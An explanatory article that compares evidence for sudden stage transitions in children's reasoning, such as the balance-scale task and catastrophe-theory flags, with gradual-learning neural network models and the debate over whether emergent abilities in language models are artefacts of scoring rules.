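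Van der Maas and Molenaar concede that rapid continuous growth could explain the data, because the sessions may have been too far apart. One child is harder to explain this way, though this is only one child out of 101. The child failed consistently in every earlier session, passed consistently in every later one, and changed during a pause of about 30 seconds between two parts of the same test.

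The same study looked for anomalous variance in three ways, with mixed results:

- **Inconsistency.** The researchers repeated four problems at the end of each test. Transitional children did contradict their earlier answers, but the guessers did so more often.
- **Alternation.** Transitional children did not stand out for switching back and forth between strategies.
- **Unusual strategies.** Of the 27 times a child answered "equal" to both kinds of problem, 15 came from transitional children. Seven of these children did it just before they began to conserve.

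The third result suggests a mechanism. Children may discover that pouring leaves equal amounts equal and then apply "equal" too widely. But one positive result out of three is modest support for the flag.

### Trying to make children change back

To test for hysteresis, researchers have to change a variable in both directions. They can't reverse a child's age, so van der Maas and Molenaar varied the misleading cue, the length of the clay. An experimenter rolled a ball of clay into a sausage 10 cm long, then 20, 40 and 80 cm, and then folded it back through the same lengths. At each step the child compared its weight with that of another ball. A child who shows hysteresis will change the answer at some length as the clay gets longer and change it back at a shorter length as the clay gets shorter.

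Of the 65 children who took part, 43 answered correctly throughout. Among the rest, the researchers found 11 response patterns that the cusp model could describe. In three of these the child switched only once, and in one the two switches came at the same length. Only two showed the predicted delay. In the other five, the child switched back at a longer length than the one that had prompted the first switch, which is the reverse of the predicted order. The researchers call this reversal strange and the whole test inconclusive, though if anything, more of these patterns count against the prediction than for it.

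A computer version with liquid did little better. Of 80 children from the seven-month study, four showed hysteresis and two showed a single switch. One child had failed every session before this test and passed every session after it, so the test itself may have set off the change.

### Siegler's rules and the balance scale

The best-known evidence for hysteresis in children's reasoning comes from another of Piaget's tasks. A child sees a balance scale with weights on pegs, held still by a pin, and predicts which side will go down when someone removes the pin. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the centre and compare the products. Robert Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007), in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, describe them as follows:

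- **Rule I:** compare the number of weights and ignore distance.
- **Rule II:** compare the number of weights, and consider distance only if the numbers are equal.
- **Rule III:** always consider both, and guess when they point to different sides.
- **Rule IV:** multiply weight by distance.

Siegler chose problems on which these rules give different answers:

| Left side | Right side | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
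|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weights on peg 4 | 3 weights on peg 4 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 5 weights on peg 1 | 5 weights on peg 3 | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
| 1 weight on peg 5 | 2 weights on peg 3 | correct | correct | guess | correct |
| 3 weights on peg 3 | 5 weights on peg 1 | wrong | wrong | guess | correct |

The third problem is a useful check because children should get worse at it when they move from Rule II to Rule III, which a general improvement in ability would not explain.

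Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II*, tested for five of the eight flags in the step from Rule I to Rule II. Their first experiment involved 314 children aged 6 to 10. The hysteresis test consisted of nine problems with two weights on each side. The weights on the left stayed on the first peg, while those on the right moved outwards from the second peg to the sixth and then back. The idea was that a child who normally ignored distance might notice it once the difference became large, and then keep using it after the difference had shrunk.

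The control test also had nine problems, but the distances stayed the same and only the shade of the weights changed. The fullest breakdown of the results comes from Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task*:

| Pattern of answers | Distance test | Control test |
|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis: switches to correct answers, then back at a smaller distance | 7 | 0 |
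| Sudden jump: switches to correct answers and stays there | 26 | 9 |
| Maxwell: switches to correct answers, then back at the same distance | 11 | 0 |

Most of the other children used Rule I or Rule II throughout. Children's scores before and after the hysteresis test formed two clusters, with relatively few scores between them. Jansen and van der Maas did not find the remaining flag, divergence. They had expected the two clusters to be more distinct on problems with five weights a side than on problems with one, because more weights should make weight harder to ignore, but they found no significant difference. They concluded that four flags out of five strongly support a discontinuous change.

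The seven cases of hysteresis are probably not due to chance. If those children had been equally likely to show the pattern on either test, all seven would have shown it on the same test only once in 64 times. The control test shows that a long run of similar problems does not produce hysteresis by itself. But it does not rule out partial sensitivity to distance as an explanation, because its distances never changed, so a child with that sensitivity had no reason to switch answers.

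Schapiro and McClelland, who built a neural network to defend a continuous account, argue that most of these children were already somewhat sensitive to distance and became slightly more so during the test. For example, a child might start answering correctly at a difference of three pegs, then still answer correctly at two as the difference shrank again. Of the seven children with hysteresis, three did shift by only one peg, but three shifted by two pegs and one by three.

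The sudden jumps are even weaker evidence. In 13 of the 26, the child got the first problem wrong and the other eight right, a pattern that a single careless mistake would also produce. Only 11 children jumped when the difference had reached four or five pegs, the point at which a sudden discovery is most plausible.

Reversing the order of the problems would help to separate the two explanations. The test would start with the largest difference, reduce it and then increase it again. If a child stopped using distance as the difference shrank, true hysteresis would mean that the child started using it again only at a larger difference than the one where they had stopped, whereas gradual learning during the test would mean that they started again at a smaller one.

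Scores from before and after the hysteresis test also give mixed evidence. Of the children who began with the typical Rule I score and improved, 57% ended up between the typical scores for Rule I and Rule II. Schapiro and McClelland take this as a sign of gradual change, but carelessness could explain some of these in-between scores. One analysis of the second test estimated that a child who follows Rule II solves each distance problem 84% of the time. At that rate, the child would miss exactly one of three such problems about a third of the time.

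A later experiment by Jansen and colleagues with 420 children supports the idea that children move from Rule I to Rule II when they notice distance. Among children using Rule I, an estimated 46% moved to Rule II after seeing problems with a growing difference in distance, whether or not they got feedback showing the right answers. Only 6% did so after seeing control problems without feedback. The move from Rule II to Rule III seems to work differently. Children using Rule II generally advanced only when they got feedback, and the gains did not last two weeks. Earlier studies had also found children alternating between Rules II and III, so Jansen and colleagues think this step may be gradual. A single task may therefore involve both sudden and gradual change.

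### Can a method find stages because it assumes them?

Siegler assigned a child to a rule if enough answers matched it, and the cut-off for "enough" was arbitrary. Jansen and van der Maas proposed a statistical replacement in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997). Latent class analysis assumes that the children belong to a few hidden groups, each with its own probability of solving each problem. The probability of a particular pattern of answers is then:

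P(pattern) = sum over groups of (group's share of children × probability of each answer in that group, multiplied together)

A computer finds the shares and probabilities that best fit the data. The researcher repeats this for different numbers of groups and keeps the smallest number that fits well. For the first test the 314 children took, the analysis found three groups. The largest group, 52% of the children, solved distance problems 2% of the time, as Rule I predicts. Another 39% solved them 90% of the time, as Rule II predicts. The last 9% did badly on everything.

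Consider a child who solves two of the three distance problems. The calculation for those three answers is:

- Rule II: 0.39 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.10 ≈ 0.032
- Rule I: 0.52 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.0002

The child is about 155 times more likely to belong to the Rule II group, so the analysis treats the wrong answer as a slip. But a child who was only partly sensitive to distance could give the same answers and would get the same label, because the model has no category for partial sensitivity. Checking how well the model fits the data offers only some protection against this mistake, because a researcher can approximate a continuous range of ability quite well by adding more groups.

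Schapiro and McClelland make this objection and add that the results depend on technical choices. Jansen and van der Maas had fitted one set of groups to the test before the hysteresis series and another to the test after it. Partly because the second set included a new Rule III group, the share of children using Rule II appeared to fall from 39% to 32%, although scores had improved. When Schapiro and McClelland used the first set of groups for both tests, the share rose from 39% to 50%.

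Researchers also disagree about whether latent class analysis can reliably detect small groups. *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task* (Shultz and Takane, 2007) reports that the method tends to find small, unreliable groups, even in simulated data. *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task* (van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen) presents new simulations in response, in which the method detects small groups reliably. Neither result settles whether the large groups are separate or are two ends of a continuum.

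The Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing tests, starts from the opposite assumption. It gives each person an ability θ and each problem a difficulty *d* on the same scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *d*)))

A person whose ability equals the difficulty of a problem has a 50% chance of solving it. If their ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is three units higher, the chance is 95%. Van der Maas and Molenaar point out that each combination of ability and difficulty gives exactly one probability. The model can therefore describe very fast growth, but not two stable states under the same conditions.

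Test scores can form two clusters even when the children's abilities form only one. For example, suppose the abilities of a large group of children follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, and every problem on a long test has a difficulty equal to the average ability. About 23% of the children will have less than a 10% chance of solving any one problem, another 23% will have more than a 90% chance, and only about 11% will have a chance between 40% and 60%. The scores will therefore pile up at both ends, so bimodality can come from the way a test turns ability into a score.

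Mark Wilson's Saltus model, named after the Latin for "leap", adds stages to the Rasch model. *The Saltus Model* explains that each person is assigned to a developmental level, and that chosen sets of problems become easier or harder by a fixed amount from one level to the next. Some problems can be harder for the more advanced group, because what they have learned misleads them. The model would therefore suit the balance problems on which people using Rule III do worse than those using Rule II. However, the researcher has to decide beforehand that levels exist and which problems will shift in difficulty. Van der Maas and Molenaar add that the model allows only continuous acceleration, so it does not describe a leap in the strict sense.

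Even if the groups are real, testing each child only once also can't show how quickly children move between them. In *Latent Class Modeling of Phases in the Development of Transitive Reasoning*, Bouwmeester and Sijtsma (2007) gave 615 children problems such as inferring that stick A is longer than stick C because A is longer than B and B is longer than C. They identified three phases but drew no conclusion about how abruptly children pass from one to the next, because their data would look the same whether the change took an afternoon or a year.

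## Can a network that learns in small steps pass the same tests?

Jansen and van der Maas read the catastrophe flags on the balance scale as evidence that children switch abruptly from one rule to another. One way to check this is to give the same problems to a learner that can only change gradually. If that learner also shows the flags, then the flags can't prove that children switch between separate rules. James McClelland, a psychologist who pioneered the use of neural networks as models of the mind, described such a learner in 1989. The axis here is training time, which stands in for a child's age, although the hysteresis test takes place within one sitting.

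### McClelland's network

The network has 20 input units, each for one fact about the scale, such as "three weights on the left" or "the weights on the right are on peg 5". A unit is set to 1 if its fact is true and to 0 if not. The ten units for number of weights feed two hidden units, the ten for distance feed two others, and all four hidden units feed two outputs, one for each side of the scale. A left output above 2/3 counts as the answer that the left side goes down, one below 1/3 as the answer that the right side goes down, and anything in between as the answer that the scale balances. The connections start at random strengths, so at first the network has no information even about the order of the pegs.

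The training set contains all 625 arrangements of one to five weights on one of five pegs on each side, plus nine extra copies of each of the 125 arrangements in which the two distances are equal. The network learns about weight first because only the number of weights can matter in 1,250 of the 1,750 problems. McClelland was not sure that children favour weight for the same reason. No part of the network stores a rule. Throughout training, the same algorithm compares the output with the right answer after each problem and changes every connection slightly.

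Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, repeated McClelland's simulations and applied tests based on catastrophe theory. They found no evidence of stage transitions and concluded that networks of this kind, which learn gradually, can't reproduce the positive results of such tests on children. This seemed to support the stage theorists.

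Schapiro and McClelland later gave the network a slightly shortened version of the test that the 314 children had taken. They trained ten networks, tested each one after every pass through the training set from the 5th to the 60th, and treated each of the 560 test sessions as a separate child. The scores clustered at the same two values as the children's. But no session produced hysteresis or a sudden jump, and 91 produced the Maxwell pattern, in which the answer switches up and back at the same distance.

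The missing flags are weak evidence about how this network learns. Schapiro and McClelland froze its connections during the test, and a frozen network without noise always gives the same answer to the same problem. The distances rose and then fell through the same values, so if the network's answer switched on the way up, it had to switch back at the same point on the way down. Even a network that had acquired the concept of distance in a single training step would have shown no hysteresis in this test.

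### Adding noise and attention

Many of the children improved during the test, although nobody told them the right answers. To allow for this, Schapiro and McClelland added a little random noise and a form of adjustable attention called gain. Each hidden unit's activity became

activity = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g* × input)),

with one value of *g* for weight and another for distance. For an input of 0.5, the activity is 0.62 when *g* is 1 and 0.73 when *g* is 2, so a higher gain gives the same information more influence.

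The gains change in response to the network's own answers. Suppose the outputs are 0.83 for left and 0.21 for right. That counts as "left side down", whose pure form is 1 and 0, so the algorithm adjusts both gains to bring the outputs closer to those values. If a difference in distance produced the answer, the gain for distance tends to rise. The network may then keep using distance even after the difference becomes smaller than the one that first triggered the switch. Both gains return to 1 before the next session.

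Schapiro and McClelland ran 1,680 sessions with 30 of these extended networks:

| Pattern in the hysteresis test | Children | Original network | Extended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Maxwell | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

The extended network thus showed the same four flags as the children, and like them it did not show divergence.

The close match is less impressive than it looks, because Schapiro and McClelland had tried several other versions first. Still, one gradual learner that shows the flags is enough for their argument. In one rejected version, the connections changed during the test instead of the gain. It produced plenty of hysteresis and sudden jumps, but its scores got worse because it had learned to favour one side of the scale. These two flags can therefore appear in a learner that is not advancing to a higher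 stage. Another version, with four graded inputs instead of 20 separate ones, left a much emptier gap between the two clusters than the children did.

### Where the model falls short

Some children changed more abruptly than the network did. Of 298 children with complete scores, 20 went straight from the typical Rule I score before the hysteresis test to the typical Rule II score after it. Only 7 of the 1,680 network sessions did so, and extra noise did not raise the number. About 35% of the children who began at the Rule I score improved during the test, compared with 12% of the network sessions that began there.

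The network's sudden jumps differ from the children's in a similar way. In 82 of its 87 jumps, the network answered only the first problem wrong, which suggests it was already somewhat sensitive to distance. Five children jumped at a difference of four pegs, which the network never did. Another six jumped at five pegs, a difference too large for the network to represent. Schapiro and McClelland accept that some children may use explicit rules and change abruptly, and suggest that a network with feedback connections might jump more often. Their conclusion that the change is typically continuous seems reasonable for most children but less convincing for these few.

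A defender of stages could also question whether the extended network learns purely gradually. Each of its answers strengthens the tendency that produced it, and this self-reinforcement can create two stable states, like the two valleys of the cusp model. The network's hysteresis might then be a small but real transition in attention. Schapiro and McClelland argue against this mainly from behaviour. For example, the two switches were only one peg apart in 27 of the 34 cases of hysteresis. That makes a large transition unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

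### The rule-based side

The best-known criticism from researchers who favour rules predates the extended network and concerns a different design, which adds hidden units as it learns. Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen (2007), in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, found that such networks never mastered torque, the product of weight and distance on which Rule IV depends. The networks also acquired rules that nobody had seen in people. Shultz and Takane blamed the strange rules on latent class analysis. Van der Maas and colleagues defended that method and pointed out that networks have trouble with problems in which the scale balances.

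Little of this applies to the step from Rule I to Rule II, which doesn't require torque. Schapiro and McClelland themselves think that people who reach Rule IV may multiply explicitly. A more relevant question is whether children do better when one side has a larger advantage in torque. The size of the advantage should affect a child with graded sensitivity but not one who follows a simple rule. Schapiro and McClelland see a steady trend in data published in 1986, whereas several researchers who favor rule-based accounts have argued that the effect exists only when the difference is extreme.

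The rule-based side also has a working model, which van Rijn, van Someren and van der Maas presented in *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task* (2003). As Schapiro and McClelland describe it, this model either retrieves the fact that distances can differ or does not, and a larger difference makes retrieval more likely. Each retrieval makes the next one easier. A small boost produces the Maxwell pattern, a medium boost produces hysteresis, and a large one produces a sudden jump. Van Rijn and colleagues did not check whether the model produces these patterns as often as children do, so the comparison with the network is incomplete. Still, a model with all-or-nothing retrieval and a model with graded attention can produce the same three patterns.

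### A plateau and a fast rise from one equation

Neither model explains why a gradual learner would spend a long time making no progress and then improve quickly. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) derived an explanation from a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network receives the name of an item, such as a canary, salmon, oak or rose, and predicts the item's properties, such as whether it can move or fly. It has two layers of connections and is linear, meaning its units only add up their inputs, with no thresholds.

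Consider one distinction, such as animals versus plants. Let *s* be its strength in the data, roughly how much of the pattern of properties it accounts for, and let *a* be the strength the network has learned so far. (These symbols have nothing to do with those of the cusp model.) A signal has to pass through both layers, so *a* is a product, *c* × *d*, of one number for each layer. The learning rule changes each number in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by the *other* number:

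τ d*c*/d*t* = *d*(*s* − *cd*) and τ d*d*/d*t* = *c*(*s* − *cd*)

Here *t* counts passes through the training data, and τ is a constant that is larger when the learning steps are smaller. If *c* and *d* start out equal, the two equations combine into

τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*).

When *a* is tiny, learning is slow even though the error is large, because each layer passes almost no signal to the other. Learning speeds up as *a* grows, then slows again as the error approaches zero.

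Take *s* = 1, τ = 100 and a starting strength of 0.0001, the value that Saxe and colleagues used in a simulation. The table compares this network with one that has a single layer, for which the equation is just τ d*b*/d*t* = *s* − *b*:

| Passes through the data | Strength learned, two layers | Strength learned, one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 86% |
| 300 | 4% | 95% |
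| 400 | 23% | 98% |
| 500 | 69% | 99% |
| 600 | 94% | more than 99% |

The two-layer network needs 351 passes to reach 10% of full strength, then only another 220 to reach 90%. The learning rule and the data stay the same, but the network learns 2,500 times as fast at half strength as at the start. Someone who tested it every 300 passes would see 4% on the first test and 94% on the second.

Weaker distinctions take longer to learn. If the distinction between birds and fish has a strength of 0.5, the network reaches the halfway point after about 852 passes, compared with 461 for animals versus plants. The network therefore learns broad categories before narrow ones, in separate waves, as children seem to. It also makes temporary mistakes, such as increasingly predicting that a salmon can fly as it learns that some animals fly. This prediction then weakens as the network separates birds from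 fish. Getting worse at particular problems, as children are expected to when they move from Rule II to Rule III, therefore does not prove that a new kind of learning has begun.

Saxe and colleagues show that the rise can be arbitrarily short compared with the wait if the starting strength is small enough. With two layers, the start would have to be about 10⁻²⁰ for the rise to last a tenth as long as the wait, because making the start ten times smaller adds only 115 passes to the wait. Depth has a much larger effect. With three equal layers, the same rule and the original start of 0.0001, the wait for 10% grows to about 1,950 passes, while the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 200.

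The solution assumes small steps, small and balanced starting connections, and no prior knowledge, so it does not describe a model that has already learned a great deal. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) reports that researchers have seen stepwise curves in larger image-recognition networks, but the theory is less complete there. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) still listed a proof covering all of training in deeper networks as an open problem. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reviews proofs for transformers, the design behind today's language models, but these proofs assume simplified attention and starting connections close to zero. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) says that in large networks these simple steps become entangled with noisy effects that involve many parameters at once. The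 equation shows that small steps can produce a plateau and a fast rise, but a particular jump in a language model may have another cause.

### From behaviour to mechanism

The catastrophe flags describe behaviour and do not by themselves identify a discrete mechanism. Van der Maas and Molenaar never claimed that the cusp model specifies one. Gradual learning does not rule out a transition either. Raijmakers and Molenaar describe a simulation of growing nerve cells in which the connection between two cells is the overlap of the areas they reach. The areas expand gradually, and this growth alone produces a full transition. At a critical point, the state of low activity ceases to exist and the average activity jumps to a much higher level.

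The two-layer network of Saxe and colleagues undergoes no such transition. Its only stable level is *a* = *s*. The level at which it knows nothing is unstable, and the network starts close to it, where learning is very slow. Yet it would pass the weaker tests. Someone who tested many copies at random moments in the first 1,000 passes would find only 22% of them between 10% and 90%, so the scores would be bimodal.

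A researcher can tell these cases apart by starting learners at different levels under the same conditions. In the two-layer network with *s* = 1, starting strengths of 0.0001, 0.5 and 1.5 all lead to 1. In the cusp model with *a* at 3 and *b* at 0, a learner that starts at −1 ends at −1.73, and one that starts at 1 ends at 1.73. To run this test on a real network, a researcher can copy it when it is half-trained, strengthen or weaken what each copy has learned, and then train all the copies on the same data. The same test can't be done with children, because nobody can set a child's understanding to a chosen level.

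## Do the jumps on AI benchmarks come from the scoring rule?

The case that abilities emerge with model scale rests mainly on results from 2020 to 2022. Researchers gave finished models of different sizes the same task and plotted the scores against size. They usually used few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples in the prompt. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, picked out three abrupt rises:

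- **Three-digit addition.** GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% right. The 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model 80%.
- **MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects.** DeepMind's smaller Gopher models stayed below 30%, where guessing gives 25%. The 280-billion model reached 60%.
- **Writing short programs.** The share of programs from Google's models that solved the problem rose from 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude.

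The rise in programming is only seven points. The rise on MMLU is large, but there were no Gopher models between 7 and 280 billion parameters, so this curve can't show how sudden the change was.

Other scores rose steadily in the same models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, also reports results on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz:

| GPT-3 parameters | Three-digit addition | TriviaQA |
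|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | under 1% | 32% |
| 2.7 billion | under 1% | 42% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 58% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 71% |

The broadest evidence came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of them by eye. They judged 67 emergent and 58 smoothly improving, and on another 45 no model beat chance. On most of the remaining 40, models beat chance but their scores did not depend on size. No type of task clearly stood out, and arithmetic had a fairly low share of emergent tasks. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of their paper.

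### From one token to a whole answer

The Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that models improve smoothly with scale and that the scoring rule makes this improvement look like a jump.

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When only one token is correct, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to it. That probability is therefore

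p = e^(−loss)

If loss falls smoothly as models grow, p rises smoothly. Now suppose the right answer has L tokens, and the test gives one point if they are all correct and nothing otherwise, a rule known as exact match. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

Token edit distance is a scoring rule that gives partial credit. It counts the tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. On average this is about L × (1 − p), so it falls in a straight line as p rises.

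| Chance that each token is right (p) | All 5 tokens right | All 10 tokens right | Average errors in 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three out of five token errors but adds only 11 points to accuracy on ten-token answers, because every token must be correct for the answer to count. Raising it further to 0.99 removes about two more of the original five errors and adds nearly 80 points.

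A small test makes the rise look even sharper. At p = 0.5, a model gets about one in 1,024 ten-token answers completely right. On a 100-question test, it will score zero about 91% of the time, and a reader may conclude that it lacks the ability. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* reports that small models make progress that ordinary tests miss.

Multiple-choice questions can hide progress even though the answer is a single letter. On a question with two options, a model gets no credit as its probability for the right one rises from 0.30 to 0.49, then gets full credit at 0.51. If the probability passes 0.50 on many questions at about the same model size, the total score will jump.

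### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match.

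The extra questions show that even the small models had some of the ability. The evidence that it improved smoothly with size is weaker, because there were only four model sizes and the largest was 26 times as big as the next largest.

The second test was a survey of BIG-bench. To find candidate jumps, the researchers took each curve of score against model size and divided its total rise by the typical step between neighbouring sizes. A curve that runs 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 gets a value of 4, while one that runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 80 gets 80. By this measure, at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence. Jason Wei had compiled a list of emergent abilities by hand, and more than 92% of the BIG-bench cases on it were scored by exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, which are both all-or-nothing rules.

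That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench uses each rule. If those two rules scored nine tasks in ten, most of the jumps would appear under them even if the rules didn't cause the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-bench often scores one task in several ways, which makes the absence of jumps under the other rules stronger evidence that the scoring rule matters. They also warn that some jumps may be due to chance, because there are so many curves to search. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give some 88,000 curves, though the paper gives the number as about a million.

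"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" compared scoring rules directly by rescoring multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump. It used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. The jumps disappeared under this rule, although other researchers have challenged the result.

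For the third test, the researchers tried to produce jumps in image models, for which they knew of no reported jumps. They trained networks of different sizes to compress photographs and rebuild them. As the networks got larger, the average error fell smoothly, but the share of photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also improved smoothly with size when scored on single images, but abruptly when they had to get several right in a row. These results show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created the jumps seen in language models.

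Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities look like artefacts, and they explicitly leave open whether language models can have real ones. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI went further in its article on the paper, claiming in a heading that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable". The paper's tests on two arithmetic tasks and its survey of one benchmark can't support that claim.

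### Tokens are not independent

The formula p^L assumes that every token has the same chance of being right, regardless of whether the others are right. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this is false but defend the formula as an approximation that reproduces the shape of the published curves.

GPT-3's results show how rough the approximation is. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that the largest model got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.4% of three-digit ones, 25.5% of four-digit ones and 9.3% of five-digit ones. If each digit were a token, the three-digit result would imply a p of about 0.93, which would give 75% on four-digit sums and 70% on five-digit sums, far above the real scores. Exact match therefore explains only part of the drop. The model must also have been worse at each digit when the numbers were longer, perhaps because there was more to carry.

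Dependence between tokens can also remove the effect. A model might have learned the method for 80% of problems, getting all ten tokens right on those and every token wrong on the rest. Each token is then right 80% of the time, as in the second row of the table, but the model gets 80% of whole answers right instead of 11%. Exact match adds no steepness here, and if a larger model suddenly learned the method for the remaining problems, edit distance would jump too. Rescoring real outputs, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with GPT-3, is therefore better evidence than the formula.

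### Jumps that survive a gentler score

Before the 2023 paper appeared, Wei and colleagues had plotted performance on three BIG-bench tasks that require a written answer, using every metric the benchmark offered, including several that give partial credit. Performance rose sharply at the same model size under every metric.

Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that some popular partial-credit metrics are steep as well. BLEU, for example, counts the runs of one, two, three and four words that an answer shares with a reference text and multiplies the results. So an answer with no matching four-word run gets zero, even a three-word answer identical to the reference.

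A jump is harder to attribute to a steep metric if it also appears in the loss. One BIG-bench task is to turn phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post replying to critics, Wei points out that the loss on this task has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. This is only one task in one family of models, but switching the metric to loss did not remove the kink.

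Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found bends of this kind in a more controlled experiment. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They plotted scores against loss for checkpoints as well as finished models, so the experiment combines model scale with training time.

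Models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), models did no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues suspect that these four benchmarks are harder. The question format does not seem to explain the delay, because scores on a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format improved from the start.

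A threshold in loss can explain a threshold in size. If the amount of training text is fixed, loss follows a scaling law of the form

loss = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the level that loss approaches in very large models, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. An ability that appears at a loss of η will then appear at

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

This also explains why the critical size differs between model families, because a smaller model trained on more or better text can reach the same loss. Du and colleagues give the example of LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta that beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

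On MMLU and C-Eval, the researchers repeated the analysis with two continuous scores, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. This is the best evidence against the view that the scoring rule fully explains the jumps, though it covers only two of the four benchmarks. However, once loss fell below 2.2, scores climbed gradually rather than jumping. Someone watching these models would have seen no useful trend before the threshold, but would have seen weak performance before strong performance.

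The 2.2 figure applies only to this experiment, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. Du and colleagues also caution that larger models may not show new thresholds.

### Probability on the wrong answers

Du and colleagues dispute Schaeffer's result with the Brier score. Take a four-option test in which each letter is right equally often. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, although neither has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge, so a smooth fall towards that level would not show that the ability is growing.

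They suspect this happened in the LaMDA comparison. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, as the size of the published numbers suggests, only the largest model beat guessing on the four tasks. The smooth curves would then obscure a real change. This argument depends on a guess about how Schaeffer's team calculated its scores.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) later found a related problem. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* examined five families of open models on widely used multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the raw probability of the right answer tracked the computing power used in training, then did the same for the scores that researchers derive from that probability.

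On one science benchmark, the raw probability of the right answer correlated closely with computing power (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. Comparing the right answer only with the other available options cut that share to about 40%. Using the Brier score barely changed the share, and using accuracy lowered it further.

To predict a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, a researcher has to predict the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the three wrong ones 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, so it chooses correctly. A larger model gives the right option 0.04 but one of the wrong options 0.05, so it chooses wrongly, even though its probability for the right answer has doubled, as a scaling law might predict.

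Wei and colleagues had seen a version of this in 2022 on three multiple-choice tasks. The average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together in smaller models and separated at about the model size where accuracy rose.

The 2023 paper treated emergence as the combination of sharpness and unpredictability, and suggested that a continuous metric would remove both. Such a metric can remove the sharpness, but the 2024 results show that its scores may still be hard to predict.

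### A smooth curve is not a forecast

Predicting a jump is much harder than looking afterward for a metric that makes it smooth. Wei accepts that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could predict exact-match scores, but when he wrote the post he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. His own team had found that loss improved early, but they could not tell from this when accuracy would rise. Researchers have since tried several forecasting methods.

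On some tasks, performance falls across several model sizes and then rises sharply, and Wei doubts that changing the metric would smooth such a curve. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, makes small models worse at some problems and large models much better. Wei takes this as a sign of qualitative change, but gradual improvement could also explain it. Suppose a model answers 20% of problems correctly without writing out any steps, and that a written solution needs five correct steps. Writing out the steps lowers the model's success rate to 8% if it gets each step right 60% of the time, but raises it to 59% if it gets each step right 90% of the time.

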